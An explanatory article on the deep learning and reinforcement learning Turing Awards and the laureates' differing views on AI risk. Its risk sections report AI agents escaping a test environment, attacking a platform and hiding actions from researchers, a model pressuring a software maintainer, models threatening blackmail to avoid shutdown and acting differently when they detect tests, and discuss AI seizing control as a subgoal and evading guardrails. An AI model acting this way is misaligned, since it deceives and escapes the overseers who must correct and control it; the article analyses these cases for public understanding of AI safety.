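# The Turing Awards for deep learning and reinforcement learning, and what the laureates say about AI risk

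## What were the 2018 and 2024 Turing Awards given for?

The Turing Award, often called the Nobel Prize of computing, is the Association for Computing Machinery's (ACM) yearly prize for lasting technical contributions to the field. ACM gave the 2018 award to Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning, and the 2024 award to Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton for reinforcement learning. Today's chatbots depend on both methods. Hinton and Bengio warn that people could lose control of AI, LeCun and Sutton reject that fear, and Barto criticises the way companies release their products.

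### The prize and its rules

ACM, founded in 1947, describes itself as the world's largest educational and scientific computing society. It has given the Turing Award since 1966, in memory of the British mathematician Alan Turing. Google pays the prize money, which quadrupled to $1 million with the 2014 award, according to Communications of the ACM's *ACM's Turing Award Prize Raised to $1 Million*. Intel had shared the cost in earlier years. Hinton was a vice-president at Google when he won, so the company paid prize money to one of its own executives, although ACM's committees evaluate the candidates.

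In the call for nominations it issued in 2024, ACM asked for technical contributions of "lasting and major technical importance to the computing community". The University of Guelph listed more of the rules in a notice to its researchers. A nomination should rest on one outstanding, trend-setting achievement, with letters of support from prominent people across the candidate's field. Committee members cannot win the award while they serve. Nominators and endorsers must also state whether they know of any way the candidate has violated ACM's code of ethics.

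Each award is named for the year before its announcement, because nominations close around the turn of the year and the committee needs time to judge them. ACM (2018) set a deadline of 15 January 2019 for the prizes it would present that June, and it announced the deep learning award on 27 March 2019. Nominations for the 2024 round closed on 15 December 2024, and ACM announced the reinforcement learning award on 5 March 2025.

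ACM gave the 2018 award for "conceptual and engineering breakthroughs" that made deep neural networks "a critical component of computing", according to the citation reproduced in ACM SIGAI's *AI Researchers Win Turing Award* (2019). It gave the 2024 award to Barto and Sutton for "developing the conceptual and algorithmic foundations of reinforcement learning" (ACM, 2025). Both citations concern only technical work, so the awards are not ACM endorsements of the laureates' views on AI risk.

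### Deep learning

A neural network is a program made of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by a connection strength, or weight, adds up the results and passes a number on. Deep learning is machine learning with many such layers. A learning algorithm adjusts the weights, example by example, until the pixels of a cat picture lead to the label "cat", without anyone writing rules for recognising cats.

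Backpropagation solves the hard part of training a network, which is working out which weights to change, and by how much, when the answer is wrong. The smallest network that shows this has one input x, one unit in the middle and one output, with a weight w1 on the first connection and w2 on the second. The output is w2·w1·x. Let x = 1, w1 = 2 and w2 = 3, and let the correct answer be 5. The network computes 3 · 2 · 1 = 6, which is 1 too high. Its loss, the number that training is meant to reduce, is half the squared error, or ½ · 1² = 0.5.

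Backpropagation works from the output back to the input. The loss changes with the output at a rate equal to the error, which is 1. A weight's gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes. Because w2 multiplied a middle value of 2, its gradient is 1 · 2 = 2. For w1, the algorithm multiplies the error by w2 and by the input, which gives a gradient of 1 · 3 · 1 = 3. The program then subtracts from each weight its gradient times a small number, the learning rate. At a rate of 0.05, w1 falls from 2 to 1.85 and w2 from 3 to 2.9. The new output is 2.9 · 1.85 = 5.365, and the loss drops from 0.5 to about 0.067. A second round would bring the output to about 5.15.

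Backpropagation finds the gradients for all of a network's weights with one forward pass and one backward pass, because each layer reuses the error signal already computed for the layer above it. Nudging one weight at a time and rerunning the network would give the same gradients, but a network with a billion weights would need a billion runs for every training step.

Unlike in the example, each unit in a real network applies a non-linear function to its result. Without it, a stack of layers could do no more than a single layer. On the way back, the error signal is multiplied by the slope of that function at every layer. The S-shaped function that researchers used for a long time has a slope of at most 0.25, so over ten layers these slopes alone shrink the signal to a millionth or less. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that this vanishing gradient problem held back deeper networks in particular.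 The rectified linear unit passes positive numbers through unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so its slope is exactly 1 wherever it is active. In their 2021 Turing Lecture, *Deep Learning for AI*, Bengio, LeCun and Hinton call it an unexpected and pleasant surprise that such units made deep networks easy to train.

ACM (2019) listed separate achievements for each of the three. The first it listed for Hinton was a 1986 paper with David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams, which showed that networks trained by backpropagation learn their own internal representations, in which units in the middle layers come to respond to useful features that nobody had specified. ACM also credited Hinton with Boltzmann machines, which he invented with Terrence Sejnowski in 1983 and which were among the first networks to learn such representations. In an interview for the University of Edinburgh, Hinton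 called them "a great idea that never worked that well".

LeCun's main achievement on the list is the convolutional neural network. An ordinary unit that takes in a picture of 28 by 28 pixels needs 784 weights, and what it learns about one corner doesn't help it in another. A convolutional layer slides one small detector, perhaps 5 by 5 pixels with 25 weights, across the whole picture, so a stroke or edge learned in one place can be detected anywhere. ACM says LeCun was the first to train such a system on images of handwritten digits, in the late 1980s. It also credits LeCun with ways to speed up backpropagation, and LeCun and Léon Bottou with the idea of building learning systems from modules through which software can compute the gradients automatically.

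Bengio's contributions are closer to language. In the 1990s he combined neural networks with probabilistic models of sequences, and AT&T and NCR used the results in a system for reading handwritten cheques. A 2000 paper introduced word embeddings, which represent each word as a long list of learned numbers. Words with similar uses get similar lists, so what a network learns about "Tuesday" carries over to "Thursday" without further training. Bengio's group later introduced a form of attention, a mechanism by which a network selects the parts of its input that matter for the word it is about to produce. Attention is central to today's language models. With Ian Goodfellow, Bengio also developed generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces artificial images while a second learns to tell them from real ones, and both improve through this competition.

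For decades few colleagues were interested. Hinton recalls in *Neural Net Worth*, a June 2019 profile of the three in Communications of the ACM, that people thought he was "completely crazy" to work on neural networks. By LeCun's account, theorists had expected training to get stuck at poor solutions, and experiments with larger networks, rather than theorems, changed their minds. Opinion turned in 2012, when Hinton and two students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered a network in the ImageNet competition, in which programs sort photographs into a thousand classes, and almost halved the error rate. They used rectified linear units and dropout, a technique that switches off units at random during training so that the network does not just memorise its examples. The laureates write in their lecture that the network was otherwise basically the kind LeCun had been developing for years.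 Its success also depended on more than a million labelled pictures that Fei-Fei Li and collaborators had collected, and on Krizhevsky's efficient use of graphics processors.

### Reinforcement learning

Backpropagation needs a target, like the 5 in the example, but for many tasks nobody can supply one. A chess player who loses after sixty moves learns that something went wrong but isn't told which move was bad. In *Developing the Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, a Communications of the ACM interview with both laureates, Sutton says the feedback in reinforcement learning is a reward or a penalty "rather than instructions about what you should have done".

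Barto and Sutton took up the problem in the late 1970s at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, where Sutton was Barto's first doctoral student. They were assigned to test a hypothesis that Barto now calls "kind of a crazy idea", that single neurons act like hedonists in pursuit of pleasure. Their work led to a general framework. An agent, a program that perceives its surroundings and acts on them, starts in some state, chooses an action, receives a numerical reward and enters a new state. Its policy is its rule for choosing actions. The value of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from there onwards. Mathematicians already had a theory of such decision problems, but it assumed that the agent knew in advance how the world responds and what rewards it gives. Barto and Sutton dropped that assumption, so the agent has to learn these things by trial and error.

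ACM names temporal-difference learning as their foremost contribution. Suppose an agent wants to estimate how good its present state is. It could wait until the game ends and count the reward, which is slow and tells it little about any single step. Temporal-difference learning uses the agent's own next prediction instead:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here V(s) is the estimated value of the current state, s′ is the next state, and r is the reward received in moving between them. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less than immediate ones, and α sets how much one experience changes the estimate. If V(s) = 0.5, V(s′) = 0.8, r = 0, γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, the bracketed term, called the temporal-difference error, is 0 + 0.9 · 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.22. The new estimate is 0.5 + 0.1 · 0.22 = 0.522.

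The agent received no reward in this step, but it still learned something because its situation turned out better than it had predicted. If the same step recurs and V(s′) stays at 0.8, V(s) will climb towards 0.72. The values of the states that lead to s will then rise too. Over many games, the effect of a reward at the end spreads back to the early moves that made it possible. Barto traces the idea to the study of animal learning, where "predictors of reward act as reward themselves".

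The actor-critic method also uses this error to adjust the policy. One part of the program, the critic, estimates values by the temporal-difference rule, and another part, the actor, holds the policy. After a positive error, such as +0.22, the actor becomes more likely to repeat the action it just took in that state, and after a negative error it becomes less likely to. Barto and Sutton also helped develop policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly in the direction that raises the expected reward. Their textbook, *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*, appeared in 1998 and is still the standard reference. By 2025 it had been cited more than 75,000 times, according to ACM.

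Neuroscientists also used the theory. In 1981 Barto and Sutton showed that temporal-difference learning could explain some animal behaviour that the standard model of conditioning could not, according to NSF's *AI pioneers Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton win 2024 Turing Award*. A 1995 study linked the algorithm to the behaviour of dopamine neurons, and later experiments confirmed the match. Sutton considers this the greatest exchange ever between engineering and the natural science of the brain.

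### How the two methods combine

The rule for V(s) works unchanged when a program can store a table with one entry per state, but Go has far more positions than any computer could list. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network that can estimate the value of any position, including those absent from its training. The temporal-difference rule can then supply the target that backpropagation needs. In the example above, the network outputs 0.5, the target is 0.72, and backpropagation distributes the difference over the weights. Barto and Sutton had once trained networks of several layers by reinforcement alone. Barto says he was very excited about this approach, but that backpropagation proved much faster.

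ACM's most prominent example is AlphaGo, a program from Google's subsidiary DeepMind that beat the best human Go players in 2016 and 2017. One of its networks proposed promising moves, another estimated the chance of winning, and a search procedure used both to look ahead. The program learned first from human experts' games and then by playing against itself, with winning as the reward.

Chatbots combine the methods in a different order. Developers first use backpropagation to train a language model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. The resulting model can continue any text but has no particular tendency to be helpful. In the second phase, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers and say which they prefer. Developers train another network to predict those preferences and use its score as the reward. The language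 model is now the policy, each piece of text it produces is an action, and training shifts the model towards answers that people would rate highly. OpenAI trained ChatGPT this way.

A point in the Turing Lecture helps explain the order. A label that picks one of N categories carries at most log₂(N) bits, or about ten bits for the thousand classes of ImageNet. A reward also carries only a few bits, so a system that learned from rewards alone would need a vast number of attempts. Text provides a new target at every word, so it makes sense to get general knowledge from prediction and save rewards for shaping behaviour.

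Developers extend the second phase to train reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. They give the model problems whose solutions a program can check, such as mathematics or coding problems, and reward attempts that end in a correct result, so no person has to supply the intermediate steps. Sutton agrees that such systems use the tools of reinforcement learning, but says people "mistakenly" call the process reasoning.

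### The dispute over credit

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist at the Swiss AI Lab IDSIA and co-inventor of an influential neural network for processing sequences, has argued for years that the 2018 laureates received credit for other people's inventions. He published a critique of the award in June 2020 and later expanded it into a report. In *Scientific Integrity and the History of Deep Learning* (2022), he announced the report and described it as a point-for-point list of factual errors in ACM's justification for the award.

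Schmidhuber's case is strong on convolutional networks. In its press release, ACM wrote that LeCun "developed" them in the 1980s, without mentioning Kunihiko Fukushima, who had published the basic architecture in 1979. Alex Waibel combined convolution with backpropagation in 1987, two years before LeCun's best-known paper on the subject. LeCun's share is still considerable. Schmidhuber's own *My First Deep Learning System of 1991 + Deep Learning Timeline 1962-2013* (2013) records that Fukushima trained his network by a different method, and that LeCun's combination of convolutional layers with backpropagation became essential to later competition winners. ACM's narrower statement about handwritten digits also stands.

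On backpropagation, Schmidhuber points to Seppo Linnainmaa, who published the modern form of the method in a Finnish master's thesis in 1970, and to Paul Werbos, who applied it to neural networks in 1982. ACM credited Hinton with demonstrating what the method could do and never called him its inventor, so this objection to the award is weaker than it may seem. Schmidhuber's better argument against ACM's wording concerns Shun'ichi Amari, who described in 1967 how to train multilayer networks by gradient descent. Amari's implementation with a student, Saito, learned internal representations, which is what ACM says Hinton and his co-authors demonstrated in 1986.

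Deep convolutional networks on graphics processors were already winning image contests before Hinton's group entered ImageNet in 2012. Schmidhuber's *2011* (2021), an essay on his own group's network DanNet, lists four contests that DanNet won between May 2011 and September 2012. In one of them, on traffic signs, its error rate was 0.56%, compared with an average of 1.16% for people and 1.69% for the entry from LeCun's team. These wins do not refute ACM's statement that the ImageNet result reshaped the field, because that statement is about influence.

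Some of Schmidhuber's other claims depend on how closely earlier work must resemble a later idea to have priority over it. He regards generative adversarial networks as an instance of his scheme from around 1990. He also describes one of his 1991 designs as formally equivalent to attention, but it is equivalent only to a simplified, linear variant of attention.

Hinton's best-known reply to Schmidhuber came in April 2020, two months before the critique of the Turing Award, after Schmidhuber had attacked another prize on similar grounds. "I have never claimed that I invented backpropagation," Hinton wrote, as quoted in Synced's *Who Invented Backpropagation?* (2020). He said that Rumelhart had invented it independently, long after people in other fields, and that the 1986 authors had failed to cite their predecessors because they did not know the history. He did claim to have clearly demonstrated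 that the method could learn interesting internal representations, which he thought made it popular. The review *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022) notes that he had made much the same concession in an interview published in 2018, before the award. Schmidhuber answered that Hinton had not challenged his facts, which was true of those about Amari and Fukushima.

Much of the disagreement is about what the prize is for. ACM asks for lasting importance and a trend-setting achievement, and by that standard the three laureates qualify even where others came first. Schmidhuber holds that credit for inventing a method should go to its inventor, and credit for popularising it to whoever did that. ACM could have met that demand by naming a few more people in its press release. The dispute revived in October 2024, when Hinton shared the Nobel Prize in Physics. Schmidhuber was again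 among the critics, Wadhwa (2024) reported in *The controversy surrounding AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's Nobel Prize misses the point*. In the University of Toronto's *In his words*, Hinton called the Nobel a recognition of a large community and thanked Rumelhart and Sejnowski by name.

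## What does Geoffrey Hinton warn of, and how strong is the argument?

Hinton warns that AI may soon be more intelligent than people, that nobody knows how to keep control of such systems, and that they could wipe out humanity. He came to this view late. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he admitted that he and his colleagues had always assumed it would be good if neural networks became more intelligent than people, as Field reported in *'Sock puppets'* (2026). On the BBC's Newsnight in September 2026, he said that he used to put the danger 30 to 50 years away, then 10 to 20, and now 10 or even fewer, according to *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网.

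### From Google to the Senate

Hinton left Google in May 2023, at age 75. Brown reports in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* that Hinton left because of his age and because he had changed his mind about how digital intelligence compares with human intelligence. Wood notes in *Godfather of AI joins calls to slow artificial intelligence* (2026) that Hinton also wanted to speak freely about the risks. Hinton did not accuse Google of wrongdoing. He believed that competition between companies and between countries made the development of AI inevitable.

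Hinton had long believed that computer models were less powerful than the brain, but language models changed his mind. Systems such as GPT-4 had started to do commonsense reasoning, and he estimated that they knew a thousand times as much as a person despite having far fewer connections than a brain. Later that month his name was at the top of a joint statement on the risk of extinction, as Fortune (2023) reported. By 2025 he was also warning of mass unemployment, which he blamed more on the economic system than on the technology. "Rich people are going to use AI to replace workers," he said, as quoted by Fortune (2026).

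The 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, which Hinton shared with John Hopfield, honoured technical work, as the Turing Award had, but it gave his warnings a larger audience. On 16 September 2026 he spoke at a closed briefing for US senators of both parties. Senator Bernie Sanders convened the briefing and announced that the physicist Max Tegmark and the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra would also attend (Stan, 2026, *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*). Hinton told reporters afterwards that Congress might have only one year left to impose safety measures (Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*).

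Three weeks later, he put the deadline at one or two years in a podcast interview, which the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网 summarised in *Hinton最新访谈* (2026). He said the briefing had made him slightly more optimistic, but that the senators who came were already more worried than most of Congress. He bases the deadline on his own judgement of how fast AI is improving, not on a model.

### Copies that pool what they learn

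Hinton has one argument for why AI could outgrow people and another for why it might then take control. The first runs as follows:

1. Many copies of one digital model can run on different machines and learn from different data at the same time.
2. The copies can combine what they have learned by exchanging changes to their weights.
3. People can pass on what they know only through slow channels such as speech and writing.
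4. Therefore digital systems can gather far more knowledge than any person, and may come to surpass people in intelligence.

Developers already train large models this way. Each copy starts with the same weights, processes its own share of the data and computes its gradients by backpropagation. The copies then average their gradients and all make the same change to their weights, so each copy also learns from the data the others processed. Suppose a weight is 2, and two copies compute gradients of 3 and 1 for it. The average is 2, so at a learning rate of 0.05 both copies change the weight to 1.9.

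Averaging works because the copies are identical. No two brains have the same wiring, so one person's connection strengths would be useless in another person's head, and people have to use language instead. A sentence of twenty words, each chosen from a vocabulary of 50,000, carries at most 20 · log₂(50,000), or about 310 bits, and in practice far fewer, because many words are predictable from the ones before. One exchange of gradients in a network with a billion weights, at 16 bits each, moves 16 billion bits. Much of that is redundant, so the difference in useful knowledge is smaller than the difference in bits, but it is still very large.

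Hinton said in 2023, "Whenever one [model] learns anything, all the others know it." That is true during training but less true of a chatbot in use. Its weights usually stay fixed until the developer trains a new version, so one copy learns nothing from a conversation that another is having.

The inference from knowledge to intelligence is harder to support than the premises about copying. AI already beats most people at many intellectual tasks, and Hinton said in October 2026 that it could plausibly do better than people at almost all of them within a decade. But to be dangerous, even a system that knows more than everyone else would also need a reason to act against people.

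### Control as a subgoal

The other argument is meant to supply that reason:

1. Developers give AI systems goals and let them choose their own subgoals.
2. For almost any goal, a system is more likely to succeed if it has more control and if nobody switches it off.
3. A sufficiently intelligent system will work this out, and will act on it unless it cares more about people than about its goal.
4. People cannot reliably restrain a system that is far more intelligent than they are.
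5. Therefore such a system is likely to take control away from people, even if nobody gave it a harmful goal.

Ma describes how Hinton illustrated this in a September 2026 interview with the Atlantic. Suppose people ask an AI to reduce atmospheric carbon dioxide. A moderately intelligent system would conclude that the best way is to get rid of people. A really smart one would realise that people wanted less carbon dioxide so that they could live in a better world, and that they probably didn't mean to be got rid of.

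On its own, the example seems to count against the warning, because the smarter system is the safer one. Hinton answers that a system can understand what people want without having the same goals. He said that at present the systems' "main concern is to achieve whatever goal you give them". He expects that even a benevolent superintelligence would often take control from people, because that is an efficient way to get things done.

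There is good evidence that AI systems adopt harmful subgoals that nobody gave them. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents told to exploit a software flaw escaped their test environment, attacked the AI platform Hugging Face together and hid their actions from researchers. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute the same month, a version of Anthropic's model Claude submitted malicious code to a real software project and set up fake accounts to pressure the maintainer. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, described the case at the Hinton Lectures. In both cases deception helped the systems complete an assignment, but neither case shows a system seeking lasting control. The institute also reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that newer Claude models attacked less often.

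The evidence on survival is thinner. "We've seen them threatening to blackmail people if they're turned off," Hinton told ABC Radio in Australia, according to Wood. The threats occurred in safety tests, which can prove that a model is capable of treating its shutdown as an obstacle but don't measure how often it would do so in ordinary use.

"Almost any goal" is also an overstatement. A system translating a letter gains almost nothing from seizing power, and it might fail at the translation if someone caught it trying. Control is most useful for long-term, open-ended goals that other people might obstruct. Even then, whether a system would pursue control depends on the goals its training has given it, and LeCun denies that intelligence by itself brings any drive to dominate. Hinton replies that developers don't know what their training produces. Human feedback rewards answers that people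 like, and a system can learn to produce those without having the goals its developers intended.

No superintelligence exists yet, so nobody can test whether people could restrain one, and Hinton relies on analogies. He compares human supervision of such a system to a five-year-old supervising an adult, and points out that there are few examples in nature of the less intelligent controlling the more intelligent. The comparison leaves out that people design AI systems and can limit what they can access. Hinton thinks such limits would fail because a much smarter system could manipulate people into acting for it. On ABC Radio he also mentioned engineered viruses and attacks on banking, power and water systems, but said that listing the ways a superintelligence could do harm missed the point, and that the task is to make sure it never wants to harm people.

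### How likely does he think it is?

The argument supports a serious possibility but doesn't establish its probability. Hinton has still given probabilities, for different events and periods. 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026) lists his early figures. Later ones appear in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), in Constantin's *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (2026), which reports a Guardian interview, and in the headline that El País gave to Alpañés's *Geoffrey Hinton, the godfather of AI* (2026).

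| Date | Probability | Event | Time span | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | about 10% | catastrophic consequences for humanity | not specified | 凤凰网 |
| December 2024 | 10–20% | AI "doomsday" | not specified | 凤凰网 |
| July 2025 | 20% | catastrophic harm to humanity | 20 years | Digital Watch |
| 9 September 2026 | 10% or more | human extinction | 10 years | 凤凰网 |
| September 2026 | well above 1%, well below 99% | loss of control | not specified | Wood |
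| 13 October 2026 | 10–20% | human extinction | coming decades | Constantin |
| 21 October 2026 | 1% | AI "will destroy us" | not specified | Alpañés |

The estimates differ more than they appear to. A 10% risk in every decade adds up to about 27% over three decades (1 − 0.9³), so the 9 September estimate is more pessimistic than the 13 October one unless most of the danger falls within the next ten years. It is also unclear whether "above 10%" was Hinton's own figure. In one 凤凰网 article, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, gives that figure, and Hinton calls 10% a not unreasonable estimate. In the other, Hinton gives the higher figure himself.

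The 1% is even odder because six weeks earlier Hinton had told Newsnight that it would be silly to put the chance at only 1%. The sources don't show whether he had a different event or a shorter period in mind, or had lowered his estimate for a time. A month later he told Channel 4 News that there was "a significant chance" of AI exterminating humanity (Kennedy, 2026, *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*).

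Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, attacked these numbers in September 2026. According to 凤凰网's *黄仁勋驳斥AI教父辛顿* (2026), he objected that no peer-reviewed research or mathematical model supports the 10%, and that it is a famous scientist's intuition backed by his scientific authority. He also called such predictions "hurtful", as Scribner reported in *Enough predictions* (2026), and said they frighten young people away from higher education.

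Hinton concedes that nobody has a scientific way to estimate the risk, because nothing like this has happened before. Everyone therefore goes by gut feeling, which he says tends to match people's economic interests. He told the Guardian that he was not predicting anything specific and wanted only to convey that the risk was serious. He said nobody would board a bus after hearing that it had a 10% chance of crashing.

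Huang's objection to the number is right, but it applies equally to his own. He told CBS that the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 was zero (Dina, 2026, *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*), and he had no better method for estimating it. Hinton's remark about economic interests may explain why Huang, who sells AI chips, sees no danger, but it doesn't show that he is wrong.

The bus comparison holds even if the figure isn't exactly 10%, because few people would board at 1% either. But it leaves out the benefits of AI, which Hinton himself considers too large to give up. It therefore makes a good case for safety work before AI is deployed, but a weaker one for not developing AI at all.

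### The forecast about radiologists

Huang's favourite example against Hinton is from 2016, when Hinton advised people to stop training radiologists. In Huang's retelling, Hinton said AI would completely replace them within five years. Huang attributes the error to overlooking that AI automates tasks, while a profession has a wider purpose. Radiologists read scans in order to diagnose disease and care for patients. He says faster reading let hospitals treat more people, which raised the demand for doctors.

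A Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, 2026), shows how much of the forecast came true. Radiologists who used AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it, and they raised no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI, though that difference could be due to chance. In interim results, AI had reduced the reading workload by 44%.

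Hinton correctly predicted that deep learning would become very good at reading medical images, but he misjudged what that would mean for radiologists. Ten years later they still have jobs and use the software in their work, and a country that had followed his advice would now be short of them. The mistake is a reason to distrust his timetables, particularly when he infers what society will do with a system from what the system can do.

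That doesn't mean Hinton always exaggerates. He says he long expected the danger from AI to arrive much later than he expects now. Huang, who claims that all of Hinton's predictions have been wrong, also overlooks the largest one, that neural networks would work. Hinton defended it for decades while most of his colleagues disagreed.

### What he wants done

Hinton does not want to end AI development. He expects great benefits for medicine, and he uses the technology himself. In the October podcast he described giving GPT a 30-year-old idea of his for an algorithm. He said GPT designed and ran the experiment within minutes, which would once have taken a week.

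Hinton wants governments to require independent evaluators to test powerful models before companies release them. He compares this to the US Food and Drug Administration's rule that a drug company must prove a new medicine is safe before selling it, whereas AI companies largely release first and deal with problems afterwards. Hinton said the senators had responded well to this comparison. Several leading companies had backed a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow down, which Hinton considered better than nothing but not good enough.

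Hinton says regulation should work like a car's steering wheel, not its brakes, but his other statements fit that image badly. On ABC Radio he supported Amodei's call and said it would be foolish to build systems smarter than people before anyone knows how to control them. A rule modelled on drug approval would act as a brake on superintelligence if no company could prove it safe, because the rule would block its release.

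Testing AI is also harder than testing drugs in one respect, because a model may recognise that it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute found that newer Claude models attacked less but more often said they were being tested. Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence if the model may behave differently outside it.

National rules would not bind developers in other countries. Hinton expects governments to cooperate on this one danger because none of them wants AI to replace people. His only doubt is whether they will act in time. In October, he and Bengio signed a letter asking for an international body to set containment standards. He is not convinced by Anthropic's argument that it must keep developing AI in case China gets there first.

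His most unusual proposal is to build AI that cares about people as a mother cares about her child. He described it in a December 2025 interview with Zhao, in *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*. It is a response to the subgoal argument. If people cannot restrain a superintelligence, their safety depends on what it wants, and a mother uses her greater power for her child's benefit. "And if we don't do that, we're toast," he said in October 2026 at the Starmus science festival in Tenerife, as quoted in EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People*.

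At the same festival, Hinton questioned whether such care would last in a system that could rewrite its own code. His own reasoning about subgoals is somewhat reassuring here, because a system that really wanted people to do well would have a reason to preserve that wish. A version without it would look after them less well. But developers don't know how to create the wish in the first place. Training on human ratings rewards answers that sound caring, whether or not the system cares.

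## Why do Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun disagree about AI risk?

Bengio proposes to address the danger Hinton describes by building AI that has no goals. LeCun thinks the danger is small because engineers can write limits on a machine's behaviour into its goals. Both expect machines to match human intelligence eventually. They disagree about whether a system with a harmless goal will adopt harmful subgoals, whether designers can specify limits that work reliably, and how soon any of this will matter.

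### How Bengio changed his mind

For most of his career, Bengio thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away. His August 2023 essay, *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, describes how that changed. He had read a draft of Stuart Russell's 2019 book on controlling superhuman AI and understood the argument, but thought it concerned the distant future. When ChatGPT came out, he first looked for failures and found some. Within a month or two, he was more impressed by its command of language and by how often it seemed to reason. GPT-4 reasoned better still, probably without any new design principle.

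Bengio had also spent two years on a method meant to give neural networks deliberate reasoning, which he thought might supply what AI still lacked. He cut his estimate for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years (2028 to 2043), with 90% confidence. He accepted Hinton's point that copies of a digital system can pool what they learn, and concluded that superhuman AI would automatically follow human-level AI. Then he read the research on AI safety and found that nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

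In March 2023 Bengio signed an open letter calling for a pause in the development of systems more powerful than GPT-4. "I probably would not have signed such a letter a year ago," he said in *Statement from Yoshua Bengio after signing open letter on giant AI systems*, published by Mila, the Montreal institute he founded.

The essay also discusses why capable colleagues disagree so strongly, using an example from nuclear physics. Enrico Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction at 10% and thought the conservative course was to play down the possibility. Leo Szilard thought it was to assume a chain reaction would happen and take precautions. Bengio sides with Szilard, while LeCun is closer to Fermi. In 2024 LeCun wrote that before anyone worries about controlling superhuman AI, somebody needs a hint of a design for a system smarter than a house cat.

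Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, which the countries at the 2023 Bletchley summit commissioned. The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), was published in February 2026. More than 100 experts contributed, and 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated an adviser. The report makes no policy recommendations. Its main findings are that AI capabilities improved rapidly, especially in mathematics, coding and autonomous operation, and that safety practices are not keeping up. Several companies added safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that a model would help novices make biological weapons. The report also found that current systems lacked the capabilities needed to cause a loss of control but were improving in relevant areas, and that models had become more likely to tell a test from real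 use.

### Scientist AI, step by step

In June 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to develop a design he calls Scientist AI. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, argue that an AI system needs three properties to escape human control: intelligence, the ability to act in the world, and goals. Scientist AI keeps the intelligence. It has no goals, and its only action is to state probabilities. It works as follows:

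1. A world model generates theories that could explain the data, in the form of statements about causes and effects. It treats "someone wrote X" as a different fact from "X is true", because people lie and make mistakes.
2. It weights each theory by how well it predicts the data and by how short it is. Every extra bit in a theory's description halves its starting probability.
3. An inference machine takes a question and a possible answer, and estimates the probability that the answer is true, averaged over all the theories.
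4. The system keeps no memory of the question, and the next one starts afresh.

The averaging matters most when the theories disagree. Suppose an AI agent proposes to install new software on a hospital's network. One theory, with a weight of 0.7, gives a 1% chance of harm, and another, with a weight of 0.3, gives 40%. The weighted average is 0.7 · 0.01 + 0.3 · 0.4 = 0.127, or 12.7%, whereas a system that used only the theory with the higher weight would estimate 1%.

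Scientist AI would judge another system's actions in the same way. It works out the plausible interpretations of a safety rule, such as "do not endanger patients", and estimates the probability that the proposed action violates at least one of them. If the estimate is above a threshold, it blocks the action. At a threshold of 1%, the installation would not go ahead. The guardrail has to be at least as capable as the agent it checks, or the agent could find a way around it. In the short term, Bengio and his co-authors would adapt existing language models to act as the guardrail. Later they would train a system from scratch, because a model that imitates people may pick up human goals.

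The main objection is that a system built only to answer questions may still become an agent. People act on its answers, so the answers change the world. For example, a forecast that a bank will fail can make the bank fail. If the system had long-term accuracy as a goal, it could give answers that made the world easier to predict.

Bengio and colleagues reply that training uses a fixed set of data, so the system cannot improve its score by changing anything outside the computer. Each question also has one correct probability, so the system cannot choose an answer for its effects. The exception is a question about an impossible situation, which has no defined probability and which the guardrail would reject. Users can avoid self-fulfilling forecasts by asking what would happen if nobody ever saw the answer. Finally, Bengio and colleagues argue that a theory with a hidden agenda has to be longer,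 and just 10 extra bits make it 1,024 times less probable before any data is considered.

The replies are good reasons to expect less agency than in today's chatbots, but they don't guarantee it. The single correct answer exists only for a perfectly trained system, and any real network approximates it. The paper is a research plan that calls for more work on this problem. It also concedes that anyone could turn Scientist AI into an agent by asking it what to do next, carrying out the answer and feeding back the result. Bengio proposes addressing that risk through security and law.

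### LeCun's case against the warnings

LeCun thinks warnings about AI risk focus on the wrong kind of machine. Dina (2026) reported in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that he called large language models a dead end at a conference in July 2026. One of his usual arguments is that a four-year-old has taken in about as much data through the eyes as a large language model reads in training, yet understands physical objects far better. The child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry roughly 2 million bytes per second, which makes about 10¹⁴ bytes. LeCun concludes that text leaves out most of what people know about the world.

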